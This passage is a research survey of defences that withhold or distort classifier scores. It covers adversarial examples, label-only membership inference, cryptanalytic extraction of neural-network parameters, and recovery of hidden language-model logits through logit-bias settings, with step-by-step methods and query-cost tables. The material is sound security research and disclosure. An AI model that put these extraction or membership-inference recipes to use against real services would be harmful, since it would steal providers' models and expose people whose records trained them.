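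AAA divides possible logit margins into intervals of length 6. Its simplest version, AAA-linear, reverses the order within each interval, so a real margin of 5 is reported as 1 and a real margin of 1 is reported as 5. Square Attack keeps only changes that lower the reported margin. If the real margin is 5, the attack rejects changes that lower it and accepts changes that raise it, until it gets stuck just below 6, where the reported margin is close to zero.

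On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 2,500 queries per image, Square Attack reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 0.1%. With AAA-linear, accuracy under attack was 80.6%. The defence worked even better against targeted attacks, with an accuracy of 91.6%.

An attacker who suspects this defense can reverse the direction of the attack. When Chen and colleagues had Square Attack accept changes that raised the reported margin, AAA-linear's accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. So they also designed AAA-sine, which makes the reported margin rise and fall in a smooth wave. Reversing the attack from the start had little effect on this version.

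Fu and colleagues found a better response, an attack that follows the scores downward until it stops making progress, then upward until it gets stuck again, and keeps alternating. This works because each stretch of a smooth wave slopes in only one direction, so it can mislead an attacker who follows the scores down or one who follows them up, but not both.

Their own defence, Dashed Line Defense or DLD, breaks the curve into many short pieces. Each real margin falls on either an upper or a lower branch, depending on its exact value:

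| Real margin | AAA-linear reports | DLD reports, upper branch | DLD reports, lower branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose the attacker moves from a real margin of 4 on the upper branch to 3 on the lower branch. The reported margin falls from 4.6 to 0.9, so the attacker keeps the change. Any further reduction in the real margin then raises the reported margin, whichever branch it lands on, unless a single step takes the real margin from 3 to below zero. An attacker trying to raise the reported margin gets stuck in the same way on the upper branch.

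Fu and colleagues compared the defences on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that a WideResNet-50 had classified correctly. They ran Square Attack in its standard form, with the alternating strategy, and in two versions that sometimes accept a worse score to escape a dead end. These are the percentages of pictures still correctly classified after up to 2,500 queries, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05:

| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Alternating attack | Lowest of the four |
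|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Random input noise, strength 0.02 | 95.8 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 53.1 |
| AAA-linear | 100 | 73.4 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| AAA-sine | 100 | 52.4 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| DLD | 100 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 60.9 |

DLD does best, but its 60.9% may overstate its protection. That figure comes from an attack that uses simulated annealing, which accepts worse scores often at first and less often later. The attack is slow even without a defence, when it left 58.1% of pictures correctly classified. A better attack designed for DLD could do more damage.

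Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, tested much the same alternating strategy against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10, with up to 10,000 queries. The strategy raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but successful attacks still took 2,946 queries on average, about 26 times the 115 needed against an undefended classifier.

That increase matters only if the attacker uses the scores. SignFlip, a label-only attack, fooled a different CIFAR-10 classifier on almost all pictures with fewer queries and a smaller perturbation budget. AAA and DLD offer no protection against SignFlip. Chen and colleagues say that AAA doesn't apply to label-only attacks, and Fu and colleagues say the same of DLD.

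Both teams focused on score-based attacks. Chen and colleagues' reason was that label-only attacks need thousands of queries. In their test, the label-only attack RamBo had almost no effect on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier after 2,500 queries with an ℓ2 budget of 1. Their argument is much weaker under ℓ∞, where RayS and DPAttack typically need a few hundred queries or fewer.

### Adding noise

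*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding fresh random noise to every picture before the model classifies it. An attacker compares two scores to learn whether a change to the picture helped, but the noise now causes part of the difference between them.

Suppose the noise typically moves the score for tabby cat by 0.01, and the attacker's change to the picture lowers the true score by 0.002. The noise in the difference between two responses is then about 0.014, so comparing them wrongly suggests that the change raised the score about 44% of the time. If the attacker sends each picture 100 times and averages the scores, the error rate falls to about 8%, but the comparison takes 200 queries instead of 2.

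The attacker can also use larger nudges, whose effect on the score is easier to distinguish from the noise. Qin and colleagues show that the defence depends mainly on the ratio between the provider's noise and the attacker's nudges. On CIFAR-10, NES still succeeded on almost every picture when both had a strength of 0.01. Very large nudges, though, make the gradient estimate less accurate. Averaging also has limits, because it gives the average score of many noisy pictures near the original, not the score of the original.

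On ImageNet, noise of strength 0.02 lowered ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0%. Even when the attackers could average and adjust their nudges, Bandits failed on 53.6% of pictures, up from 2%, and NES on 24.5%, up from zero. But Square Attack failed on only 10.1% and needed hardly any extra queries. Qin and colleagues also trained the model further on noisy pictures so that it could tolerate noise of strength 0.05. Square Attack's failure rate then rose to 14.6%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 71.2%.

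Unlike AAA and DLD, input noise can interfere with a label-only attack. Close to the decision boundary, the noise can push a picture to either side, so the same query may return "tabby cat" once and "lynx" the next time. This can mislead a binary search or a test of which direction is better. The attacker can repeat the query and use the majority label, which again takes more queries. The noise also sometimes gives honest users the wrong label for pictures near the boundary.

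Random Logit Scaling, proposed by Dashtbani and colleagues, avoids this by adding the randomness at the end. For each query, it multiplies all the logits by the same random number, which changes the scores but not their order. A multiplier of 0.5 lowers the cat photograph's score for tabby cat from 0.59 to 0.41, and a multiplier of 10 raises it to 0.9997.

They draw the multiplier from a range as wide as 0.5 to 1,000. About 99% of that range is above 10, so nearly every response for the cat photograph would give tabby cat a score of 0.9997 or higher, which is little more useful than the label alone.

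On ResNet-50, the wide range cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 48.5%. Successful attacks needed only 14 queries on average, which suggests that most were on easy pictures that the attack could fool before it needed reliable scores. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, averaging ten responses per picture raised the success rate only from 36.3% to 42.5%. But RayS, which uses only labels, had fooled a ResNet-50 on nearly every picture within the same budgets. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't work against label-only attacks.

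### Rounding

A simpler option is to round the scores. If a service rounds to two decimal places, an attacker can't see a change from 0.591 to 0.589, and a gradient estimated from such small differences comes out as zero. A change from 0.59 to 0.57 remains visible, so rounding hinders attacks that rely on tiny changes to the input more than attacks that make large ones.

Rounding hides more information when the classifier is very confident. With two competing classes, the top score rounds to 1.00 whenever the gap between their logits is larger than about 5.3. If the gap starts at 10, the attacker has to close almost half of it before the rounded score changes. Larger changes to the input can help, and so can averaging over noisy copies of an image, which is how Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score from labels.

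Rounding scores does little harm to honest users, since few need a third decimal place. Coarser rounding withholds more information from both users and attackers, and eventually leaves little more than a label. Rounding a score doesn't change the label, so a label-only attack works exactly as before.

### What honest users lose

Users often need to know how far they can trust a prediction. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports a confidence of 80%. The expected calibration error is the average gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy. Dashtbani and colleagues measured it for several defences on a CIFAR-10 classifier:

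| Defence | Change in accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.7% |
| AAA-sine | none | 2.2% |
| Input noise, strength 0.01 | −0.8 points | 3.0% |
| Input noise, strength 0.02 | −3.4 points | 4.5% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | none | 4.0% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | none | 4.5% |

AAA improves calibration because it adjusts the logits both to make the margin mislead attackers and to keep the top score accurate. In Chen and colleagues' test, the adjustment increased the processing time per picture only from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds.

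Scores for single pictures can be far off even when the average error is low. Under DLD, a real margin of 5 can appear as 0.3. With two competing classes, the user would see 57% and 43% instead of the 99% and 1% the model computed. Someone who sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer would send this one unnecessarily. Dashtbani and colleagues name medical decisions and the detection of unfamiliar inputs as uses that depend on reliable scores.

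### Making the model itself harder to fool

Withholding or altering scores hides a classifier's weaknesses, whereas adversarial training is meant to remove them. In adversarial training, the developer creates adversarial examples while training the model and teaches it to label them correctly.

*RobustBlack* tests black-box attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 (about 0.016). One of the attacks, LGV, creates its adversarial images using surrogate models and needs no feedback from the target, so withholding scores would have made no difference. It fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90% of images, but an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on less than 3%.

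The table gives success rates for Square Attack, which uses scores, and SignFlip, which doesn't, each with 1,000 queries. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, most of which use full access to the model.

| Model | Training | Square Attack | SignFlip | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard adversarial | 20.6% | 4.6% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50 | standard adversarial | 16.1% | 4.3% | 43.8% |
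| WideResNet-50 | standard adversarial | 15.1% | 3.8% | 42.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | adversarial, with much more varied data | 8.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Swin-L | adversarial, with much more varied data | 8.7% | 1.7% | 26.0% |

Square Attack succeeded about four to six times as often as SignFlip, so withholding scores could still help a provider whose model is already hard to fool. But SignFlip isn't the strongest untargeted label-only attack, so the benefit is probably smaller than this gap suggests. AutoAttack's results show that even these models mislabel many more pictures than the black-box attacks found.

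Adversarial training protects mainly against small changes. When allowed changes about three times as large, DPAttack fooled an adversarially trained model on about half of the pictures using only labels. The choice of surrogates also matters. An attack that combines several surrogates with feedback from the target succeeded against Swin-L on 1.3% of pictures with ordinary surrogates and on 12.6% with adversarially trained ones.

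The main drawbacks of adversarial training are that it can take several times as much computation as ordinary training and that it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, an ordinary WideResNet-50 classified 77.1% of pictures correctly, and an adversarially trained one 66.3%. *RobustBlack* argues that very large models trained on more varied data can now avoid this loss of accuracy.

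AAA resists Square Attack better than adversarial training does, keeping 80.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified compared with 67.4%. But AAA barely moves the decision boundary, so the model remains vulnerable to surrogate-based and label-only attacks, which adversarial training also resists. A provider can combine the two kinds of defence. When Qin and colleagues added input noise to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, Square Attack's failure rate rose from 15.9% to 38.6%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell from 61.6% to 58.2%.

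### When is withholding scores worth it?

The case for withholding scores rests on the price of queries. The table applies the price of $1 per thousand queries, and a response time of one second, to median query counts from earlier tests:

| Attack | Goal | Feedback | Median queries | Cost per picture | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | untargeted | full scores | 11 | 1 cent | 11 seconds |
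| DPAttack | untargeted | label only | 39 | 4 cents | 39 seconds |
| NES | targeted | full scores | 11,550 | $12 | 3 hours |
| Partial-information attack | targeted | top score | 49,624 | $50 | 14 hours |
| Proxy score from labels | targeted | label only | 2.7 million | $2,700 | 31 days |

The untargeted attacks are against ResNet-50 and the targeted ones against Inception-v3. An attacker can shorten these times by sending several queries at once.

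For an untargeted attack on an ordinary model, withholding scores adds a few cents and less than a minute, which will deter few attackers. For a targeted attack, it can add thousands of dollars and several weeks. The last row overstates today's cost because newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries when they work, but they still fail often, as GuidedRay did on ImageNet.

Extra queries matter most where the provider limits or charges for them. Some providers may also monitor query histories for signs of an attack, which makes a long attack riskier. If the model runs on the attacker's own machine, extra queries mainly add time.

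One argument against withholding scores is that an attacker needs to find a mislabelled picture only once. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, it will keep mislabelling that picture, and other people can use the picture without making any queries of their own. Withholding also deprives every honest user of the scores. A clinic that asks a doctor to check every prediction below 90% confidence, for instance, would have to check all of them or none. Providers may have other reasons to withhold scores, such as protecting private training data or the model itself, but as a defence against adversarial examples, withholding them makes the most sense when targeted attacks are the main worry and users need only the label.

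## Do attacks on training data and on the model itself survive the loss of scores?

Both kinds of attack still work without full scores, but the number of queries they need varies widely. An attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data nearly as well from labels as from scores, but may need up to a few thousand queries per record instead of one. Attackers can also copy a model exactly from labels, though so far only if it is a small network, and often with billions of queries. Commercial language models used to return only their top few scores, but attackers could recover the rest through another setting in the same interface.

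### Was this record in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a record, such as a photograph or a patient's data, and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. The answer can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour has had cancer.

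Score-based attacks rely on overfitting, in which a model partly memorises its training examples. Such a model usually gives higher top scores to those examples than to new ones. The simplest attack sends the model a record once and guesses that it was a training example if the highest score is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker can train a similar model, called a shadow model, on data of the same kind. The attacker knows which records the shadow model was trained on, so they can find the threshold that best separates those records from others.

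An attacker who sees only a label can guess "member" whenever the label is correct. Researchers call this the gap attack, because its accuracy depends only on the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data. If half of the tested records are members, then

accuracy of the attack = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

If a model correctly labels all of its training data but only 70% of new data, the gap attack is 65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

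Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, improved on the gap attack by measuring how stable the correct label is when the input changes. They used three kinds of change. The first is a small rotation or shift of the picture. The attacker queries a few altered copies, and a small classifier tuned on the shadow model predicts membership from the pattern of right and wrong labels. The second is random noise, where the attacker counts how many noisy copies keep the correct label. The third is an adversarial perturbation, where the attacker runs HopSkipJump to measure the distance to the decision boundary and guesses "member" if it is above a threshold.

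Distance can replace confidence because the two rise together in simple models. In logistic regression with two classes, the score of the predicted class is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), where t = |w · x + b|

and the distance from x to the decision boundary is t / ‖w‖. The record with the higher score is therefore always further from the boundary. In a deep network this holds only approximately, so Choquette-Choo and colleagues had to test whether it was close enough.

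The table shows each attack's accuracy on a balanced set of members and non-members. CIFAR-100 and MNIST contain images, and the other datasets contain hospital, shopping, location and census records. The last column shows results for the boundary-distance attack on the image datasets and the noise attack on the others.

| Dataset | Gap attack | Full scores | Label only, many queries |
|---|---|---|---|
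| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Texas (hospital) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

The label-only attacks were never more than four points behind, and on MNIST and Purchase they were ahead. Since an attacker can always ignore scores, these two results reflect the limits of the score-based attack more than the value of scores. That attack queries only the record itself, while the label-only attacks also query points near it. Combining scores with the extra queries might work better still, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues didn't test this.

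In tests on CIFAR-10, the boundary-distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the score-based attack, which cost about $0.25 per record at the query price used in the tests. With fewer than 300 queries per record, the noise attack worked better, and fewer than 100 were enough to beat the gap attack by four points.

These models were unusually easy targets. By the formula above, a gap attack with 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 means the model was 67 points more accurate on its training data than on new data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues chose small training sets because earlier score-based attacks had used them. Their results show that membership inference can work with only labels on models where it already worked with scores, but not that it works on every deployed model.

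### Defences that mask the scores

MemGuard, a defence against membership inference, alters a model's scores without changing the predicted label, much as AAA does against adversarial examples. It reduced the score-based attack to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, on MNIST and on all four datasets of records, but the label-only attacks worked as well as before.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this strategy confidence masking and argue that it can't protect membership, because anyone who receives the scores also receives the label. They suggest the gap attack as a simple check. On the Location dataset, MemGuard reduced the score-based attack's accuracy to 50%, but an attacker who made one query and looked only at the label was still right 72.1% of the time. When a score-based attack does much worse than the gap attack, the defence has probably stopped only that attack, and the model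 still leaks membership.

Adversarial regularisation is a defence that trains the classifier against a simulated score-based attacker, so it changes the model as well as its output. The real score-based attack's accuracy was then within three percentage points of random guessing, but label-only attacks still did significantly better because the gap between training and test accuracy had hardly narrowed.

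Reducing overfitting is a more direct remedy, but it can also make some attacks more accurate. Training on shifted copies of each picture raised a CIFAR-10 model's test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and made the score-based and boundary-distance attacks less accurate. The attack that queries shifted copies became more accurate, because the model had overfitted to those copies too. Only two methods consistently reduced leakage: a strong penalty on large weights, and differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record. Both made the models considerably less accurate, though the loss was smaller when training started from a model trained on other, non-private data.

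### How many false alarms?

Average accuracy can make an attack look more useful than it is. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacks found nearly all members. On a balanced test, an attack that finds every member and has an overall accuracy of 88% wrongly flags 24% of non-members. If only one in a hundred people the attacker checks was in the training data, the attack wrongly flags about 24 people for each member it finds.

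For this reason, researchers now usually measure how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate. *LeakBoost* (2026) does the same and treats overall performance as supplementary, on the grounds that privacy risks are most serious where the attacker makes few mistakes.

The gap attack does badly by this standard. It flags every correctly labelled record as a member, so its false-positive rate equals the model's test accuracy. If a classifier labels 95% of new pictures correctly, the attack flags 95% of non-members. In the boundary-distance attack, the attacker can raise the threshold to flag only records very far from the boundary. But good average performance doesn't guarantee that distance identifies those extreme cases as well as scores do.

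The closest test in the 2021 paper covered only outliers, records with few similar neighbours, and measured the share of accusations that were correct. The boundary-distance attack matched the score-based one there too. This is encouraging for a label-only attacker, but the test did not measure performance at a fixed low false-positive rate.

### Membership inference on language models

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. In the label-only setting, the attacker sees only the generated text. With scores, the attacker can calculate the probability the model assigns to each token of a suspect passage. An unusually high average suggests that the passage was in the training data.

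*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) compares score-based and label-only attacks on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect attack. In one group of tests, the score-based attack just described reached 0.79 to 0.83, while three label-only attacks used for comparison reached only 0.50 to 0.54. In another group, the score-based attack reached 0.81 to 0.83 and the label-only attacks 0.68 to 0.73. Losing the scores therefore reduced performance far more in these tests than it had in those of Choquette-Choo and colleagues on small, overfitted classifiers. In a third group, even the score-based attack reached only 0.58 or 0.59, so losing the scores could not reduce performance much before it fell to the level of guessing.

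The paper's own attack, PETAL, estimates the missing probabilities from how close words are in meaning. Suppose the suspect passage continues with "puppy" and the model generates "dog" at that point. The two words are close in meaning, so the model probably gave "puppy" a fairly high probability. If it generates "invoice" instead, the probability of "puppy" was probably low. PETAL makes this comparison for each token, combines the results into one score for the passage, and compares that score with a threshold. As with the boundary distance, the attacker replaces a hidden score with a measurable quantity that tends to rise and fall with it.

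*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes a label-only version of another attack, In-Context Probing, that borrows the idea of replacing probabilities with similarity in meaning. That attack works on models fine-tuned on a smaller dataset after their main training. The 2026 paper itself also uses only generated text, but its question is broader: whether the training data contained a given entity, rather than one exact passage.

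In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs what a class looks like, such as one person's face. This attack also has label-only versions, which move a generated image away from the decision boundary and deeper into the target class's region.

### Solving equations to copy a model

In model extraction, the attacker wants a copy of the model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish two goals. Accuracy means the copy does the same task about as well, and fidelity means it gives nearly the same output as the original on every input. Training a surrogate on the target's labels can achieve accuracy, but fidelity usually requires the attacker to work out the model's parameters.

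For simple models with visible scores, this is a matter of solving equations, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Take a logistic regression with two inputs, x and y, and two classes. If p is the score of the positive class, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x + w₂y + b

Each query gives one linear equation, so three queries are enough to find the three unknowns:

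| Query | Score | log(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | b = −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0 | w₂ = 2 |

With labels alone, the attacker learns only whether x + 2y − 2 is positive. Binary search along each axis finds where the label changes, at (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the line through these points is the decision boundary. If each search takes 20 queries, the attack needs about 40 queries instead of 3. For a classifier with 784 inputs, it would need about 15,700 instead of 785.

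An attacker who sees only labels can copy the model's decisions but can't recover the scale of its parameters, and so can't copy its confidence. For example, a model with w = (10, 20) and b = −20 gives the same label as the original everywhere, but much more extreme scores.

### Finding neurons from bends in the decision boundary

Deep networks are harder because they contain many neurons whose effects overlap. A common neuron, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Wherever no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function. An attacker who can find the inputs at which neurons switch can calculate those neurons' weights.

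Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and its label changes where y + max(0, x − 1) reaches 2. The second term is a ReLU neuron that switches on at x = 1. An attacker who sees raw logits can move along the line y = 0 and watch the output stay constant until x = 1, then start to rise. An attacker who sees only labels sees a single change along that line, at x = 3, and can't tell from that point alone where the neuron switched on.

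The neuron still bends the decision boundary. The boundary is the horizontal line y = 2 up to x = 1, then slopes down along y = 3 − x. A label-only attacker who follows the boundary finds the bend at (1, 2), and a second bend caused by the same neuron would be enough to determine the line x = 1.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, were the first to recover a deep network's parameters from labels. They list five levels of feedback, with raw logits ranked above full scores. They knew of no earlier attack that had recovered an equivalent network from anything less than raw logits, and several earlier papers had recommended returning only labels as a defence. As with adversarial examples, researchers went from the richest output to the poorest and largely skipped the top-k setting.

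Top-k scores might be almost as useful here as raw logits. If the two highest softmax scores are precise, they give the difference between two logits. The slope of that difference changes whenever a neuron that affects it switches on or off, so the attacker could detect these changes even far from the decision boundary. Rounding the scores would make this much harder, because the attacks on raw logits rely on very precise numbers.

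The 2024 attack sampled points on the decision boundary instead of following bends. It recovered the linear function that applied near each point and combined these functions into a model. The number of possible combinations of active and inactive neurons grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the experiments stopped at four hidden neurons and two classes. The largest network still had 100,489 parameters, because each hidden neuron had 25,120 inputs. Extracting it took about 107 million queries.

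### Larger networks

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, removed the exponential computation by using bends, which they call dual points. The attack recovers one layer at a time:

1. Use binary search to find a point on the decision boundary, then follow the boundary until it bends.
2. Measure the boundary's direction on both sides of the bend.
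3. Repeat many times, and group the bends that belong to the same neuron.
4. Calculate each neuron's weights from its group, up to an unknown scale and sign.
5. Work out on which side of the bend the neuron is active, which gives the sign.
6. Use the recovered layer to interpret bends caused by the next one.

They applied the method to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. By their estimate, the earlier label-only attack would have needed on the order of 2²⁵⁶ steps. But their experiment was a proof of concept that used information a real attacker wouldn't have. They computed the boundary's direction from the model's parameters, assumed that earlier layers had no errors, and left the slow grouping step out of the running time.

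Later work dealt with several of these shortcuts. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives faster ways to group the bends. In one test with 2,000 bends, they cut the time from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute.

Step 5 was also difficult. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues followed the boundary away from the bend on both sides and measured how soon a neuron in a later layer switched. This tends to happen sooner on the side where the target neuron is active, but the difference is often small, and following the boundary takes many queries. The method in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) instead compares the neuron's weights with the two boundary directions the attacker has already measured, so it needs no extra queries. With 50 bends per neuron,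 it found the correct sign for 506 of 510 neurons, compared with 337 for the older method.

This allowed them to attack trained networks without any inside information. The table compares the label-only results:

| Attack | Network | Parameters | Hidden neurons | Queries | Inside information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Dong and colleagues | one hidden layer, random weights | 100,489 | 4 | 107 million | no |
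| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | CIFAR-10, four hidden layers | 935,370 | 832 | not given | yes |
| Ito and colleagues | MNIST, four hidden layers | 13,546 | 64 | 5.3 billion | no |
| Ito and colleagues | MNIST, six hidden layers | 14,090 | 96 | 106 billion | no |

The copies agreed with the original MNIST networks on 98.5% and 99.9% of random inputs. These inputs were noise rather than digits, so agreement on real digits could differ.

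Collecting bends took nearly all of the queries, about 265,000 per bend. The number is so high partly because measuring the boundary's direction requires a separate search for each of the 784 inputs, on both sides of the bend. Copying the smaller network would cost $5.3 million at the earlier price of $1 per thousand queries, although a laptop can train a similar digit classifier in minutes.

The attacks also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, can submit any numbers as input and gets responses computed with high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would not meet the second assumption. A label-only attack of this kind on a commercial image classifier is therefore unlikely in the near future.

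### What do the labels cost in model extraction?

Chen, Tang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of feedback levels. They recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from labels, and compared the result with an earlier attack on the same layers that used raw outputs:

| Feedback | Queries | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | 164 million | 42 hours |
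| Label only | 2.1 billion | 13 hours |

The label-only attack needed about 13 times as many queries but less computing time. The running times come from different implementations, so the difference in computing time may be weak evidence of feedback's effect. Both attacks recovered only about 2,550 weights and a few biases.

The gap could widen in deeper networks. Ito, Miura and Todo point out in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that some neurons are active for almost every input. These neurons hardly ever switch, so the attacker has no bend in the boundary from which to calculate their weights. The attacker can't ignore them either, because they affect every later layer. In their experiments, the number of queries needed to see certain neurons switch grew exponentially with depth.

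They recover the effect of an always-active neuron from bends in the next layer. Such a neuron passes on its weighted sum unchanged, so the attacker can merge its weights with those of the neurons that receive its output. The resulting parameters may differ from the originals, but the copy behaves the same as long as the neuron stays active.

### Recovering a language model's hidden scores

A language model's API may return the logarithms of the scores for only the five most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. OpenAI's API also lets users add a number, called a bias, to the logits of particular tokens, for example to stop the model from writing a certain word. When Carlini, Paleka and colleagues developed their attack, biases also changed the reported log-scores, so the researchers could use them to bring hidden tokens into the top five.

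The cat classifier can illustrate the method, if we imagine that its API returns the top two scores and accepts biases. The logits are 3.0 for tabby cat and −1.0 for toaster, and toaster's score is hidden. The attacker adds 5 to toaster's logit, which makes it 4.0. The API now returns toaster with a log-score of −0.48 and tabby cat with −1.48. Both contain the same unknown term from the softmax denominator, which disappears when the attacker subtracts one from the other:

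toaster's logit − tabby cat's logit = (−0.48 − (−1.48)) − 5 = −4

If an API shows five scores and lets users add biases to tokens, an attacker can keep one token as a reference and recover the scores of four others per query. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* also describes using biases to reconstruct all the scores. A limit of five scores hides very little if the user can choose which five to see. Clarifai's option to request the score of a named concept would undermine a top-k limit in the same way.

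Even one visible score can be enough. If the attacker lowers toaster's logit by 1, tabby cat's score rises from 0.5934 to 0.5976, because toaster now takes up less of the total. The size of the rise reveals toaster's original score:

toaster's score = (1 − 0.5934 / 0.5976) / (1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.011

The method depends on a tiny difference between two large scores, so it is sensitive to rounding.

An attacker who sees full score vectors can recover part of the model. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix to get one logit per token, so all its logit vectors lie in a space of only h dimensions. The attacker can find h by collecting vectors for different prompts until new ones are combinations of earlier ones, then counting the independent vectors. The same vectors also reveal the matrix, up to a transformation that can't be determined from the outputs.

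Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's models with the company's permission:

| Model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the recovered sizes were correct. The attack copies only the last layer, and its designers saw no obvious way to extend it to other layers.

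### The same attack without scores

With biases, the attacker can also do without scores entirely. In the cat example, the attacker adds a bias to toaster and checks which label comes first. A bias of 3.9 leaves tabby cat on top, and 4.1 puts toaster there. Binary search narrows the switching point down to 4, the difference between the two logits. Image attacks can search for the decision boundary in the same way, but here the attacker changes the logit directly and doesn't need to find a suitable change to the picture.

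Searching for one token at a time is slow, so the faster versions adjust many tokens together. The table shows the average number of queries per logit and how precisely each method recovered it:

| Visible output | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-scores | reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-score | small change in bias | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only | simple binary search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
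| Chosen token only | best method | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The attack is still possible without the scores, but it takes about 15 times as many queries, 3.7 per logit instead of 0.25.

### What did providers change?

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. A user of OpenAI's developer forum wrote in *Logit_bias does not work now* that a change on 3 March stopped biases from affecting the reported log-scores. Biases still affect which token the model produces. In the cat example, however large a bias the user added, the API would now report either toaster's original score or no score for it.

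OpenAI's help pages still describe biases from −100 to 100. The version of the attack that needs no scores remains possible in principle where a model accepts these biases and reliably returns the highest-scoring token. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues suggest replacing biases with a list of forbidden tokens, which would prevent the attack while keeping one of the main uses of biases. Other options are to add noise to the logits or limit the number of biased queries per prompt, but noise makes the output less useful, and limits require the provider to track users' queries.

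Many newer models no longer return scores at all. Users report in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that OpenAI's reasoning models have not offered log-probabilities since o1-preview. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support them. A developer reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two Google models don't return them either, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

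Top-k output is still available, however. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user gives a working request for the 20 highest log-probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. Two models from the same company can therefore give different levels of feedback, so an attacker has to check which outputs and settings each one supports.
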